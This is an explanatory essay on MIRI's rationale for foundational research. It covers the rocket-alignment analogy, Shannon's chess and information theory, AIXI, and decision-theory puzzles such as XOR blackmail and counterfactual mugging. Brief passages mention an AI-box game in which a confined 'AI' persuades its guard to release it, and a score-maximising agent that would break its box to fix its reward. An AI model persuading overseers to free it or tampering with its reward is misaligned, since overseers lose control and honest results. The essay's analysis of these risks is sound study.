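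In the essay, decision theory is on Soares's list of candidates for the role of calculus or gravitation. The dialogue has no equally direct counterpart. The closest is Beth's complaint that nobody can explain why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun. Alfonso assumes she is afraid it will, but she means that people who can't answer such a basic question don't know enough to plan a Moon landing. One reader wrote that the dialogue made MIRI's interest in decision theory understandable. Before that, this reader had come to doubt that MIRI was working directly on problems it foresaw in AI systems, but had no other explanation for its work.

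### Newton's cannonball

Beth's cannonball problem comes from Newton. In *De mundi systemate*, published in 1728, the year after his death, he imagined someone throwing a stone from the top of a high mountain on an Earth with no air. The faster the throw, the farther away the stone lands, until at a certain speed it circles the Earth and returns to the mountain.

To find that speed, we can compare how far the stone falls with how far the ground curves away beneath it. In a short time *t*, gravity pulls the stone down by ½*gt*², where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared, and it does so however fast the stone is moving sideways. In the same time, a stone with horizontal speed *v* travels a distance *vt*. Over that distance, the surface of a sphere of radius *R* drops below a straight line by about (*vt*)²/2*R*. If the two drops are equal, the stone is as high above the ground as when it started:

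½*gt*² = (*vt*)²/2*R*, so *v*² = *gR* and *v* = √(*gR*)

NASA's *MMS Math Guide Supplemental Problems* gives the Earth's radius as 6,378 km. The speed is therefore √(9.81 × 6,378,000), or about 7,910 metres per second. A full circuit is 2π*R*, about 40,070 km, and takes a little over 84 minutes.

Soares asked about the angle as well as the speed, and intuition fails on the angle. If we fire the ball straight up at 7.9 km/s, it rises one Earth radius above the ground and falls back. If we tilt the cannon only one degree above the horizontal, the ball follows an ellipse whose lowest point would be about 111 km underground, so it hits the surface nearly on the opposite side of the planet. It stays up only if we fire it level. Anyone who thinks we reach space by going up will get this wrong. In Marketplace's *Astronaut Reid Wiseman was wrong about how rockets get to space* (2023), Wiseman admitted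 that he was "far too old" before he realised that rockets accelerate almost parallel to the Earth.

The calculation so far uses only the strength of gravity at the ground, but by Newton's law of gravitation the pull weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so gravity there is 60², or 3,600, times weaker. Replacing *g* and *R* in the formula with *g*/3,600 and 60*R* gives a speed of about 1.02 km/s. The Moon has 60 times as far to go as the cannonball and travels √60 times more slowly, so its orbit should take about 465 times as long. That is 465 × 84.4 minutes, or just over 27 days, which is close to the actual figure of 27.3 days. The same reasoning answers Beth's question about the Sun. The Earth is always falling towards the Sun, but it also moves sideways fast enough to keep missing it.

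The numbers also show what is wrong with Alfonso's plans. During a three-day flight the Moon moves about 264,000 km, roughly 76 times its own width, so pointing at it is hopeless. Aiming ahead of it is better, but the Earth's gravity slows the rocket and bends its path the whole way, and the pilot has to know by how much. (Another reader noticed that Alfonso would be nearly right if he started from low orbit. Firing the engine towards the Moon as it rises over the horizon does more or less get a spacecraft there. The craft is already moving in that direction, so the burn stretches the far side of its orbit out to the Moon's distance, and in the days it takes to get there the Moon moves round to meet it.)

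### From the cannonball to a rocket

A great deal is missing from √(*gR*). There is no air in it, and a real cannonball moving at 7.9 km/s near the ground would burn up. There is no fuel in it either. NASA explains that a rocket creates thrust by expelling mass, so it has to carry what it will expel, and early in the flight it must also accelerate the fuel that it will burn later. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the relevant formula in 1903:

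starting mass ÷ final mass = *e*^(gain in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

Engines that burn kerosene typically have an exhaust speed of about 3 km/s. At that exhaust speed, a rocket needs a starting mass about 14 times its final mass to gain 7.9 km/s, so about 13 of every 14 tonnes on the launch pad are fuel and oxidiser. Air resistance and the climb raise that share further.

Steering is missing too. Beth suspects that fins are useless in space, and she is right, because they work by pushing against air. She also suspects that a pilot can correct a good course but can't turn round as an aeroplane would if the course is badly wrong. To reverse direction in orbit, a rocket would have to lose 7.9 km/s and gain as much the other way. By Tsiolkovsky's formula, its mass at the start of the manoeuvre would have to be nearly 200 times its mass at the end.

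In his comment on decision theory, Bensinger used this gap between the theory and the machine to explain what he wanted from the research. Working out that gravity follows an inverse-square law is very different from designing a rocket, and nobody can build one from the law alone. But a designer who understands gravitation will have a much easier time, because she can plan. Suppose she is considering gunpowder, whose exhaust moves at about 1 km/s. The cannonball calculation gives her the speed she needs, and Tsiolkovsky's formula then gives a starting mass about 2,700 times the final mass. She can rule out gunpowder and look for a better fuel without building anything. A designer who didn't know the required speed might spend years building larger and larger gunpowder rockets, each flying higher than the last.

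Bensinger hoped that understanding counterfactuals would help AI developers in the same way. But he could not offer an equivalent of 7.9 km/s, a number or principle from decision theory that had already ruled out a design.

### Objections to the analogy

Readers of the dialogue know from the start that Beth is right. She suspects that fins will fail at great heights and that flight becomes easier to predict above the weather, and readers agree because they learned it at school. One reviewer complained that these asides would probably strike people who doubt MIRI as smug and irritating. MIRI's researchers could not be as sure of their own hunches, as Soares admitted in the essay MIRI published. He wrote that calculus and gravitation are obvious choices only in hindsight, and that early researchers would also have had fruitless options, such as Aristotelian physics or the aether, the substance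 that people once thought filled space. A physicist studying the aether could have used most of Beth's arguments to defend that work.

A defender of the dialogue replied that Yudkowsky meant it to explain how MIRI saw its own research, not to show that MIRI was right. Readers who took it this way often found it useful, and several said they finally understood what sort of work MIRI was doing. But one reader who was just learning about the research came away less convinced of its value, partly because they expected AI researchers to be much more competent than the spaceplane engineers in the story.

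Alfonso also never makes the most natural suggestion, which is to launch some rockets and see where they go. Real rocket builders do this. In April 2023 a SpaceX rocket blew up before it reached orbit. Zvi (2023), in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*, wrote that nobody had been hurt as far as he had seen, and that the company would have to repair the launch pad and try again. MIRI fears that a comparable failure with a superintelligent AI would leave nobody to try again. One reader supplied this missing argument by writing extra lines for Beth, in which the first rocket to miss the Moon destroys the Earth, the Moon and the Sun.

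Another reader answered that an analogy has to match only in the respects people use it for, and that the case for getting AI right the first time had been made elsewhere. That defends most of the dialogue, but not Beth's claim that rocket alignment is the most urgent problem because it will take the most time. A problem that takes a long time to solve is urgent only if people can't finish solving it after the early failures, and Beth gives no reason to think they can't.

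Even if a final failure would be irreversible, people might learn enough from earlier and safer tests. The reviewer who complained about the asides sketched how this argument usually goes. The sceptic proposes studying AI systems slightly smarter than people, behind security that only a much smarter system could break. The defender of MIRI answers that nobody has a theoretical reason to expect that studying slightly clever systems will show how extremely clever ones would behave. He adds that Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI in a text-only game, twice persuaded his guard to let him out.

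The history of spaceflight gives some support to both of them. In January 1959 the Soviet probe Luna 1 missed the Moon by about 6,000 km because an engine burn was mistimed, even though its builders knew Newton's laws well. Luna 2 hit the Moon that September, but the Soviet Union needed about a dozen attempts before a probe landed softly in 1966. Apollo 11 later landed people on the first attempt. One reader cited this as evidence that engineers can solve a very hard problem without catastrophic trial and error. They succeeded because they could tolerate the earlier failures, and because gravity acts on a crewed spacecraft just as it does on an empty one. Soares doubted that AI has this second advantage. In his example of Bob, the mock dictator, the test differs from the real situation in the one respect that matters.

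A critic reviewing the history of rocketry pointed out that orbital mechanics was only one of many hard problems. Chemists spent decades looking for fuels that were powerful enough to reach space and stable enough not to explode on the pad. Researchers mostly abandoned some promising compounds that carried fuel and oxidiser in a single molecule, because they tended to explode at random. Later, parts of the space shuttle had to survive temperatures from −155°C to 1,650°C, which required materials that nobody had made before the space programme. The critic thought that someone in 1800 who wanted to reach the Moon could have guessed that chemistry and metallurgy would be useful, but not which parts of them. Such a person would have been wrong to scold chemists who were trying to liquefy gases for not working on how to get to the Moon.

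Beth could accept all of this, since she agrees that engineers will design the rocket and never calls trajectories the only problem. But in our world the theory came before the engineering, the reverse of the order in her story. Newton published his laws in 1687, more than two and a half centuries before the fuels, metals and electronics needed for spaceflight were available. Her imagined world is possible, but the history of spaceflight gives no reason to think it likely. Any argument that AI will follow the order in her story therefore has to rest on facts about AI.

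The most serious objection is that decision theory covers less of its task than Newtonian mechanics covers of a Moon landing. Landing on the Moon requires moving through space in a particular way, so a theory of motion is very nearly a theory of the task. It also shows what to adjust: the direction, timing and length of each burn. The reviewer argued that what an AI does depends on at least how it makes decisions, what it perceives about the world, and what its goals are. Research on agent foundations is mainly about how it makes decisions. People can't know everything that a much more perceptive system will notice, and a perfect theory of choice would not give the system good goals. If the goals were good, the reviewer added, a superintelligent system could probably improve its own reasoning better than we could. It was also unclear what anyone would adjust in an AI after learning how ideal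 agents decide.

Soares gives a partial reply in his essay. He thought that learning to steer a rocket reliably in any direction was harder than going on to steer it to a chosen spot on the Moon. Similarly, he expected that anyone who could make a powerful computer reliably pursue a goal as simple as producing diamond would have done a large share of the work on alignment. The theory would then include how a system comes to have a stable goal, and choosing a good goal would come later. This makes the analogy fit better, but only for a theory that covers how systems acquire and keep goals. A theory of which boxes to take in Newcomb's problem is much further from such a theory than Newton's cannonball is from a flight to the Moon.

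Another reader thought that AI differs from rocketry because a rocket's parts keep their functions throughout the flight, which makes the rocket possible to model. A self-improving AI would be like a rocket that uses its own exhaust to melt and recast its other parts in flight. MIRI's researchers would probably have agreed, since their work on tiling agents was about what an agent can preserve while it rebuilds itself. But this difference means that they were looking for a theory harder to find than celestial mechanics, without any self-improving AI to observe as astronomers had observed the planets.

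Beth's estimate that the chance of success is roughly zero also depends on the Moon being a small target. The Moon covers about one two-hundred-thousandth of the whole sky, so a rocket that leaves in a random direction will almost certainly miss. If the Moon filled half the sky, Alfonso's methods would do fairly well. The dispute about precision between MIRI and critics such as Carlsmith is about whether the AI systems that people could live with are a tiny target or a broad one, and the rocket analogy presupposes a tiny one.

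Yudkowsky later used rockets in a related argument for pessimism. He granted that he was bound to be wrong about something, but said that when people build their first rocket, their mistakes don't usually make it fly twice as high on half the fuel. This is a good point about someone who has a design and expects it to work, because most departures from a working design make it worse. A critic replied that judging a problem's difficulty in advance is different, because people list everything that might go wrong. Some of those dangers will turn out not to exist, which makes the problem easier than it looked.

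## Shannon's chess program and information theory as models

The rocket story is about an imaginary civilisation, but MIRI's researchers also used a real precedent, the work of Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In 1950 Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfect chess, and MIRI took from his paper a test of whether people understand a problem. Two years earlier he had founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. Soares and Yudkowsky cited only the chess paper when they explained the test, but information theory is the clearer case of people gaining a concept they had lacked.

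### Poe and the Mechanical Turk

In the early nineteenth century, audiences in Europe and America paid to watch a machine called the Mechanical Turk play chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that a person must be hiding inside it. He was right, but his main argument was bad. Poe knew of Charles Babbage's calculating machines and pointed out that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before. He concluded that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the last and the opponent may do anything.

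Soares told this story in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), and Yudkowsky repeated it in a 2016 talk at Stanford that MIRI published. Both admired Poe's essay. Yudkowsky thought Poe had even found the hard part of chess, which is how fast the possibilities branch. But Poe did not know how a mechanism could deal with branching.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) pointed out a different mistake of Poe's. Poe assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that sometimes wins, so he took the Turk's occasional defeats as proof of a human operator. But a perfect machine needs vastly more computing, even though anyone who knows how a machine could play chess at all also knows, in a sense, how one could play perfectly.

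### Perfect chess

Shannon's method does not require a player to know what the opponent will do. It is enough to assume that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the player. He gave an example in which White has three possible moves and Black has three possible replies to each. Every resulting position gets a score, and higher scores are better for White. The nine scores here are hypothetical, but the figures in the last column are Shannon's:

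| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Worst for White |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +3 | +1 |
| B | +9, −7, +2 | −7 |
| C | 0, +5, −6 | −6 |

Move B could lead to the best position, scored +9, but Black won't allow it. White should play A, which has the highest minimum score. This is why programmers call the method minimax.

The scores are still only guesses about who is ahead. To get rid of the guesses, a program can follow every line of play to the end of the game, where the rules settle who has won. Every line does end, because the rules limit how long play can go on without a capture or a pawn move. The program then works backwards and gives each position *p* a value V(*p*):

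- If the game is over, V(*p*) is +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win.
- If it is White's turn, V(*p*) is the highest value among the positions White can move to.
- If it is Black's turn, V(*p*) is the lowest value among the positions Black can move to.

These three lines fully specify how to play perfect chess. They also answer Poe's objection, since the opponent's freedom only adds branches to the tree. Shannon imagined a game between two players with unlimited intellects, who would look at the pieces for a moment before one resigned or they agreed to a draw.

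No real machine can follow the recipe. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. A computer that examined a million lines of play per second would need about 10¹⁰⁶ years to choose its first move. (Shannon wrote "over 10⁹⁰ years", which is true but far too modest.)

He therefore proposed stopping the search after a few moves and estimating the value of the positions reached. His rough formula gave nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. It took off half a point for each badly placed pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move. Because the estimate stands in for the result of a full search, a programmer can work out where it will mislead. For example, when White has taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, the formula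 gives White a nine-point advantage that will vanish on the next move. Shannon therefore wanted the program to use the formula only in quiet positions.

According to *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess*, one description called the play of the best chess algorithm at the time "aimless". Deep Blue, which beat the world champion 47 years after Shannon's paper, still searched a shortened version of his tree.

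### The unlimited-computer test

In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky concluded that "If we can't solve it with unbounded computation, we are confused." He meant any computation that takes a finite amount of time and memory, however large. If we can solve a problem that way, we "merely" need faster algorithms, though for chess that took another half-century of work.

Soares said that nobody knew how to program even an imaginary computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and robotic factories, to solve his diamond problem. In a footnote to *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, Soares (2017) added a more modest task that he also could not program, putting a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects, and a faster computer would not help with either task.

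He divided the open problems in AI into those that people could solve by brute force with enough computing power, and those that they could not solve however much they had. He thought deep learning was a powerful tool for the first kind. MIRI worked on the second kind, and looked for problems that mathematicians could make progress on immediately, that ordinary AI research would probably not solve, and that people could not safely leave to an AI.

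Like Bensinger with probability theory, Soares did not expect anyone to run the ideal solution, and he pointed out that Deep Blue never computed a full game tree. Shannon's trees let programmers state what their shortcuts approximated, and Soares and Fallenstein argued that without the trees it would be hard to justify confidence in any chess heuristic. The test is therefore consistent with MIRI's premise that people can build powerful AI without understanding it. Builders who fail the test might still eventually produce a strong chess program by blind trial and error, but they could not explain why it should play well.

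It is also possible to pass the test by cheating, so a simplified problem is a useful test only if it keeps the difficult part of the original. Yudkowsky's example was a program that plays noughts and crosses and can rewrite itself. Before it adopts a new version, it checks the new version's reply in every possible game. This is safe, but only because the old version can do all of the new version's computation. The program therefore avoids the original question, which was how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

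### AIXI

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000, is the closest equivalent of minimax for agents in general. Unlike a chess program, which is given the rules of the game, AIXI has to discover how its environment works. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about that environment. On each turn it takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and discards every program that would have produced a different observation or reward.

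Each surviving program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations count for more. Suppose AIXI has observed 0, 1, 0, 1 and only two programs remain. One is 10 bits long and alternates forever. The other is 15 bits long and switches to all 1s after the fourth digit. The shorter program has 2⁵, or 32, times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI assigns a probability of 32/33, or about 97%, to the next digit being 0.

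AIXI then chooses the plan with the highest score:

score of a plan = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × (total reward from the plan if *q* is the environment)

The sum runs over all surviving programs *q*, and the plan can depend on what AIXI observes along the way. This is a tree search like Shannon's, except that AIXI takes a weighted average over possible environments instead of assuming the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the player.

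Strictly speaking, AIXI fails Yudkowsky's version of the test, because it considers infinitely many programs and no finite calculation can always determine whether a program will ever produce its next output. But a large enough computer could run a version that limits the programs' length and running time. Soares had a version like this in mind when he said that people already knew how to solve computer vision by brute force. Given an indestructible box that displayed pictures and questions about them and scored the answers, such a version would learn to answer very well.

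The box has to be indestructible because the program is built only to maximise the score. If it found a way to open the box and fix the score at the maximum, it would do that instead of answering. To make diamond, an agent has to examine its model of the world and estimate how much diamond there would be. AIXI never examines the inner workings of its hypotheses, and nobody knows how to find the carbon atoms in an arbitrary program that predicts the right observations. If the agent later learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, it would also have to recognise diamond in a model that no longer treats atoms as basic.

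In the 2017 footnote, Soares said that with an arbitrarily large computer he could write a program that strongly changed the future, but he could not make it pursue even a simple goal of his choosing. He took this as a sign that people were less obviously confused about making AI capable than about aligning it.

AIXI did matter to some of the people who build AI. Soares reported in *MIRI's Approach* that DeepMind's founders named four signs that it was time to work on general AI, including the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which developed Hutter's ideas. This suggests that a model nobody can run may persuade people to start building AI, though it does not show that AIXI influenced what they built.

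AIXI also stands outside its world. Garrabrant and Demski, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), call such agents "dualistic", meaning that they are larger than their environment and affect it only through fixed channels. A chess program is separate from its board in this way, since no move can damage the computer, whereas a robot can drop an anvil on its own processor. Garrabrant and Demski used AIXI partly as a contrast with the agents they cared about. But they also felt that they really understood how AIXI works, and they wanted to understand an agent inside its world equally well.

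Soares and Fallenstein applied the test to decision-making. A first attempt at an ideal procedure looks as simple as minimax. The agent lists its available actions, works out what would happen if it took each one, and picks the best. In chess, the rules specify the legal moves and the position each one leads to. But for an agent that is part of the world, working out what would happen requires an account of counterfactuals, which nobody had. Even with a computer the size of Jupiter, a programmer would not know how to write that step.

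### A noisy telephone line

Shannon's chess paper solved a problem whose rules everyone knew. His 1948 paper on communication also changed what the problem was.

Consider a line that carries one binary digit at a time and flips 11% of them at random. The obvious remedy is to send each digit several times and let the receiver take a majority vote:

| Times each digit is sent | Errors after the vote | Message digits per use of the line |
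|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1 |
| 3 | 3.4% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.20 |
| 11 | 0.05% | 0.09 |

More repetition reduces errors but slows the message. Shannon proved that an engineer can nearly eliminate errors without reducing the speed to almost nothing. Every noisy line has a capacity. At any speed below it, a suitable code can make errors as rare as we like, but no code can do so at speeds above it.

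For a line that flips a fraction *p* of its digits, the capacity is 1 − H(*p*), where H measures how uncertain the receiver is about each flip:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.11, then H is about 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50. The capacity is therefore about half a bit per use, where a bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. The repetition scheme in the last row of the table runs at less than a fifth of this capacity and still gets one digit in 2,000 wrong.

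We can see where the half comes from by counting. If we send 1,000 digits, the line will flip about 110 of them, and there are roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ likely patterns of flips. Each message is therefore likely to arrive as one of about 2⁵⁰⁰ strings. Since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, there is room for about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ÷ 2⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰⁰ messages whose likely results do not overlap. Choosing one of these messages conveys 500 bits, or half a bit per digit. Shannon showed that if we stay slightly below this limit and choose the code at random, the overlaps become negligible as the strings get longer.

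Engineers had been improving telephone lines for decades before Shannon's theory. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had measured rates of transmission in the 1920s, but their measures did not account for random noise as Shannon's did. An engineer in 1940 could ask how to reduce errors but not how close her line was to its capacity, because nobody had the concept. Once Shannon had supplied it, people knew that much better codes existed and when to stop looking for improvements, but they still had to find the codes. The first practical ones to come very close to capacity appeared in 1993, after a wait about as long as the one for Deep Blue.

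MIRI made similar arguments about other theories. Soares thought probability was a particularly good analogy, because people trying to formalise uncertainty had run into paradoxes for hundreds of years before Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave the subject proper foundations. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) gives a similar history of causality. Philosophers argued for centuries about whether people could infer causes from observation, and in the 1990s Pearl and others proved that they sometimes can, even without an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that does it in seconds. MIRI saw each part of its own research as somewhere on the same path from philosophy to engineering.

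### Whether agents are like chess or telephones

Shannon could begin with things that already worked. Anyone with a telephone line could count its errors, and he chose chess partly because its moves and goal are sharply defined. AI developers have no goal as clearly defined as checkmate. Soares answered that people have a fairly good record of working out theoretical foundations decades ahead when they try hard enough. He cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who developed a theory of computation before electronic computers existed.

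Turing did have examples to study, though, in the human clerks who calculated with pencil and paper, and Kolmogorov could draw on centuries of gambling and insurance. MIRI's researchers could likewise study people, who are agents of a sort, but the researchers had no agreed measure, like an error rate, that could show one theory of agency to be better than another. Defenders of two-boxing reject the obvious candidate, how well an agent does by its own standards, when they say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality.

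An exact theory may also fail outside the subject it was made for. *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics* recounts how psychologists enthusiastically applied information theory to the mind in the years after 1948. Early experiments suggested that people's reaction times grew in proportion to their uncertainty, measured in bits, but the pattern soon broke down. Donald Laming, who had published one of the most careful versions of the idea in 1968, later called it hopeless. Shannon had been sceptical too. His theorem remained true of telephone lines but did not explain how people think. A theory of ideal agents could likewise be exact and still describe trained neural networks badly.

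Readers of *MIRI's Approach* objected to assuming an unlimited computer. One, jacob_cannell, thought the test belonged to an older kind of computer science that looks for exact solutions. He compared modern machine learning to computer graphics, which has no right answer, only approximations that take different amounts of computation. He also suggested that assuming unlimited computing could make a problem harder, because people are then tempted to predict an endlessly branching future and define good outcomes across all of it. Children, he argued, manage with a small model of the world, and their values grow along with it.

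Soares replied that he was not looking for exact solutions and would be astonished if the answer did not involve a lot of statistics. He added that someone with too much computing power can leave it unused. Another reader accepted this but thought the assumption could still direct attention to the wrong questions. AIXI can use a single model of everything, so it seems mysterious how an agent should keep its goal when that model changes. A limited system has to switch constantly between rough and detailed models, and its designers would have to connect them just to make it work. Soares partly answered this in a footnote to his essay, where he suspected that a brute-force method for building models with several levels would be much easier to scale down than AIXI's method of learning. If so, the problem is the choice of AIXI as the ideal, and a better ideal might guide research better.

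The game of Go shows that passing the test can be a poor guide to how much work remains. Minimax is the ideal solution to both Go and chess, so by MIRI's standard people were not confused about either game after 1950. But in 1998, the year after Deep Blue's victory, a strong amateur gave one of the best Go programs a head start of 29 stones and still won. Go programs reached the top level of play only after developers combined tree search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions.

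The test also fits awkwardly with MIRI's work on logical uncertainty. A computer that could work out every consequence of what it knew would have no such uncertainty, but an agent that is part of the world it reasons about would still have it, even with unlimited computing. Such an agent cannot simulate the whole world, because the world contains the agent and its computations. Two agents that try to predict each other face the same obstacle, however large their computers are. One reader blamed the resulting paradoxes on the assumption of unlimited computing and wanted to start from strictly finite agents. Soares and Fallenstein had already made a related point in their agenda, that reasoning about a world one is part of is inherently reasoning under logical uncertainty.

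## Why Newcomb-like problems were read as signs of confusion

MIRI's evidence that people had no good account of counterfactuals came largely from Newcomb-like problems, in which the world contains a prediction or copy of the agent's way of choosing. Bensinger wrote in his 2018 comment that MIRI worked on decision theory because a cluster of issues, including counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination, exposed "holes or anomalies" in the best available understanding of good reasoning. Updatelessness means choosing the policy that looked best before one's observations and keeping to it afterwards. Coordination is the problem of how agents who can reason about one another reach results that suit them all.

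In a later exchange with a critic, Bensinger wrote that the main reason for the research was that CDT and EDT both recommend strange and inconsistent behaviour, not a fear that developers would mistakenly build CDT into an AI. He took this behaviour to mean that people had misunderstood something basic about decisions, even what makes a choice the right one. He expected that clearing this up would also help explain how optimisation works.

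A critic can resist this inference by denying that the recommendations are bad, or by accepting that they are bad but denying that anyone is confused. Both replies depend on the details of the puzzles.

### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Two players in separate rooms must each cooperate or defect, and they can't communicate. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the players are psychological twins who know that they reason in exactly the same way. The table gives one player's winnings:

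| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs match those in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

A player following CDT reasons that nothing she does can affect her twin's choice. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. A player following EDT treats her own cooperation as evidence that her twin is cooperating too, so both cooperate and each gets $1,000,000.

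Because the twins reason identically, they will always make the same choice. The CDT player knows this, yet she compares her options by supposing that only her own choice changes. The puzzle therefore bears on counterfactuals as well as coordination. Both players would rather have $1,000,000 than $1,000, and only their method of comparing options keeps them from getting it.

### XOR blackmail

So far EDT looks like the better theory, but Soares and Fallenstein devised a case in which it costs its followers money. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is always right and always honest finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor then sends her a letter if exactly one of these statements holds ("XOR" is a programmer's term for "exactly one of the two"):

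- The house has no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

When the letter arrives, the homeowner under EDT reasons that if she pays, her house must be sound, and if she refuses, it must have termites. Losing $1,000 is much better news than losing $1,000,000, so she pays. Under CDT she reasons that the termites are already there or they aren't, so she keeps her money.

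We can also compare the two policies before any letter arrives. Suppose 1% of houses have termites. A homeowner who would pay gets the letter whenever she has no termites, so her expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. A homeowner who would refuse gets it only when she has termites, and her expected loss is $10,000. Being willing to pay therefore costs a homeowner $990 on average and doesn't reduce her chance of termites.

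Self-knowledge does not save the EDT homeowner. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she pays even if she already knows that she will.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the CDT homeowner makes the right choice for an odd reason. Asked what would have happened if she had paid, she will say that the letter would still have come, the termites would still be there, and she would be $1,000 poorer. Her answer implies that a predictor who is always right would have made a mistake. They think the same flaw makes CDT agents fail in the other puzzles.

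### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In a version of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher's 2006 book, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. Suppose the agent sees both boxes full.

CDT and EDT now agree. The agent knows what is in the boxes, so its choice is no longer evidence about anything, and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. But the predictor can work this out too, so followers of either theory almost always find the second box empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, and everyone takes the $1,000 when the other box is empty, the two policies have these expected values:

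Leave the $1,000 when both boxes are full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Take both boxes when both are full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

If the second box is opaque, an EDT agent takes only that box and usually gets rich, but if it is transparent, she takes both and usually doesn't. She would therefore pay to be blindfolded. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that an agent can expect to do worse by learning more, since she could always ignore what she learns.

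Most people think it is rational to take both boxes when they can see that both are full. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert. She will take him to the city only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once he is there. Many people think a rational traveller would pay. But if we value his life at $1,000,000, a traveller who has reached the city is in the same position as an agent looking at a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions which vary so much with the story deserve little trust. That is reasonable, but it also applies to the intuition that the traveller should pay, which favours their theory.

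### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov described a case in which the agent knows that paying will bring it nothing. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and it asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails.

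According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, which comes from the forum where much of this debate took place, both CDT and EDT agents refuse. The coin has landed, so paying would simply cost them $100. An updateless agent pays, because it asks which policy looked best before the toss:

Pay on tails: ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: $0

Even a CDT agent might pay if Omega offered it this game every day, since paying today could improve its chances of getting $10,000 tomorrow. The puzzle is difficult because the game happens only once.

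In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski used this case to separate updatelessness from judging whole policies instead of single acts. An agent that judges policies using everything it now knows still refuses to pay after seeing tails, because it knows that Omega will not hand out $10,000. To pay, it has to judge the policy as if it had not yet seen the coin. An agent using timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, also refuses to pay, and MIRI's researchers moved on to updateless theories.

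### How functional decision theory answers

In all four puzzles, the agent's way of choosing also matters somewhere else. A twin follows it in another room. The blackmailer, the predictor with the boxes and Omega each work out what it will lead to and act on the answer. Ordinary decisions rarely involve anything like this, so it makes little difference whether we ask what an act would cause or what it is evidence for. In these puzzles the theories disagree because they differ about what depends on the choice:

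| Puzzle | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma against an exact copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| XOR blackmail, after the letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both | Take both | Leave the $1,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay, if updateless |

Yudkowsky and Soares think the two standard theories err in opposite directions. An EDT agent supposes that everything correlated with its act would change if the act did, including whether the house has termites. A CDT agent supposes that only the effects of its act would change, so it imagines that its twin would choose differently from it, or that its predictor would be wrong, in this one case.

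Functional decision theory (FDT) uses a diagram of dependencies and Pearl's "do" operation, as CDT does, but applies the operation at a different point. Under CDT the agent sets its act to *a*. Under FDT it sets the output of its decision procedure to *a*, and recalculates everything that depends on that output:

FDT: choose the *a* with the highest Σ P(*o* | do(my procedure outputs *a*)) × U(*o*)

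To explain this kind of dependence, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, we can be fairly sure the other does too, although neither affects the other. It would be strange to imagine one correctly giving a different answer while the other still gave 7336. If both calculators are pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink. An FDT agent lets everything that depends on the same computation vary together and ignores coincidences.

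An FDT agent cooperates with her twin and leaves the $1,000 behind because the twin's choice and the predictor's forecast both depend on what her decision procedure outputs. Whether the blackmailer sends the letter also depends on that output, but whether the house has termites does not, so she refuses to pay. When she sees a full box, she knows which situation she is choosing for, but she still judges each choice by how it would affect her chances of seeing a full box.

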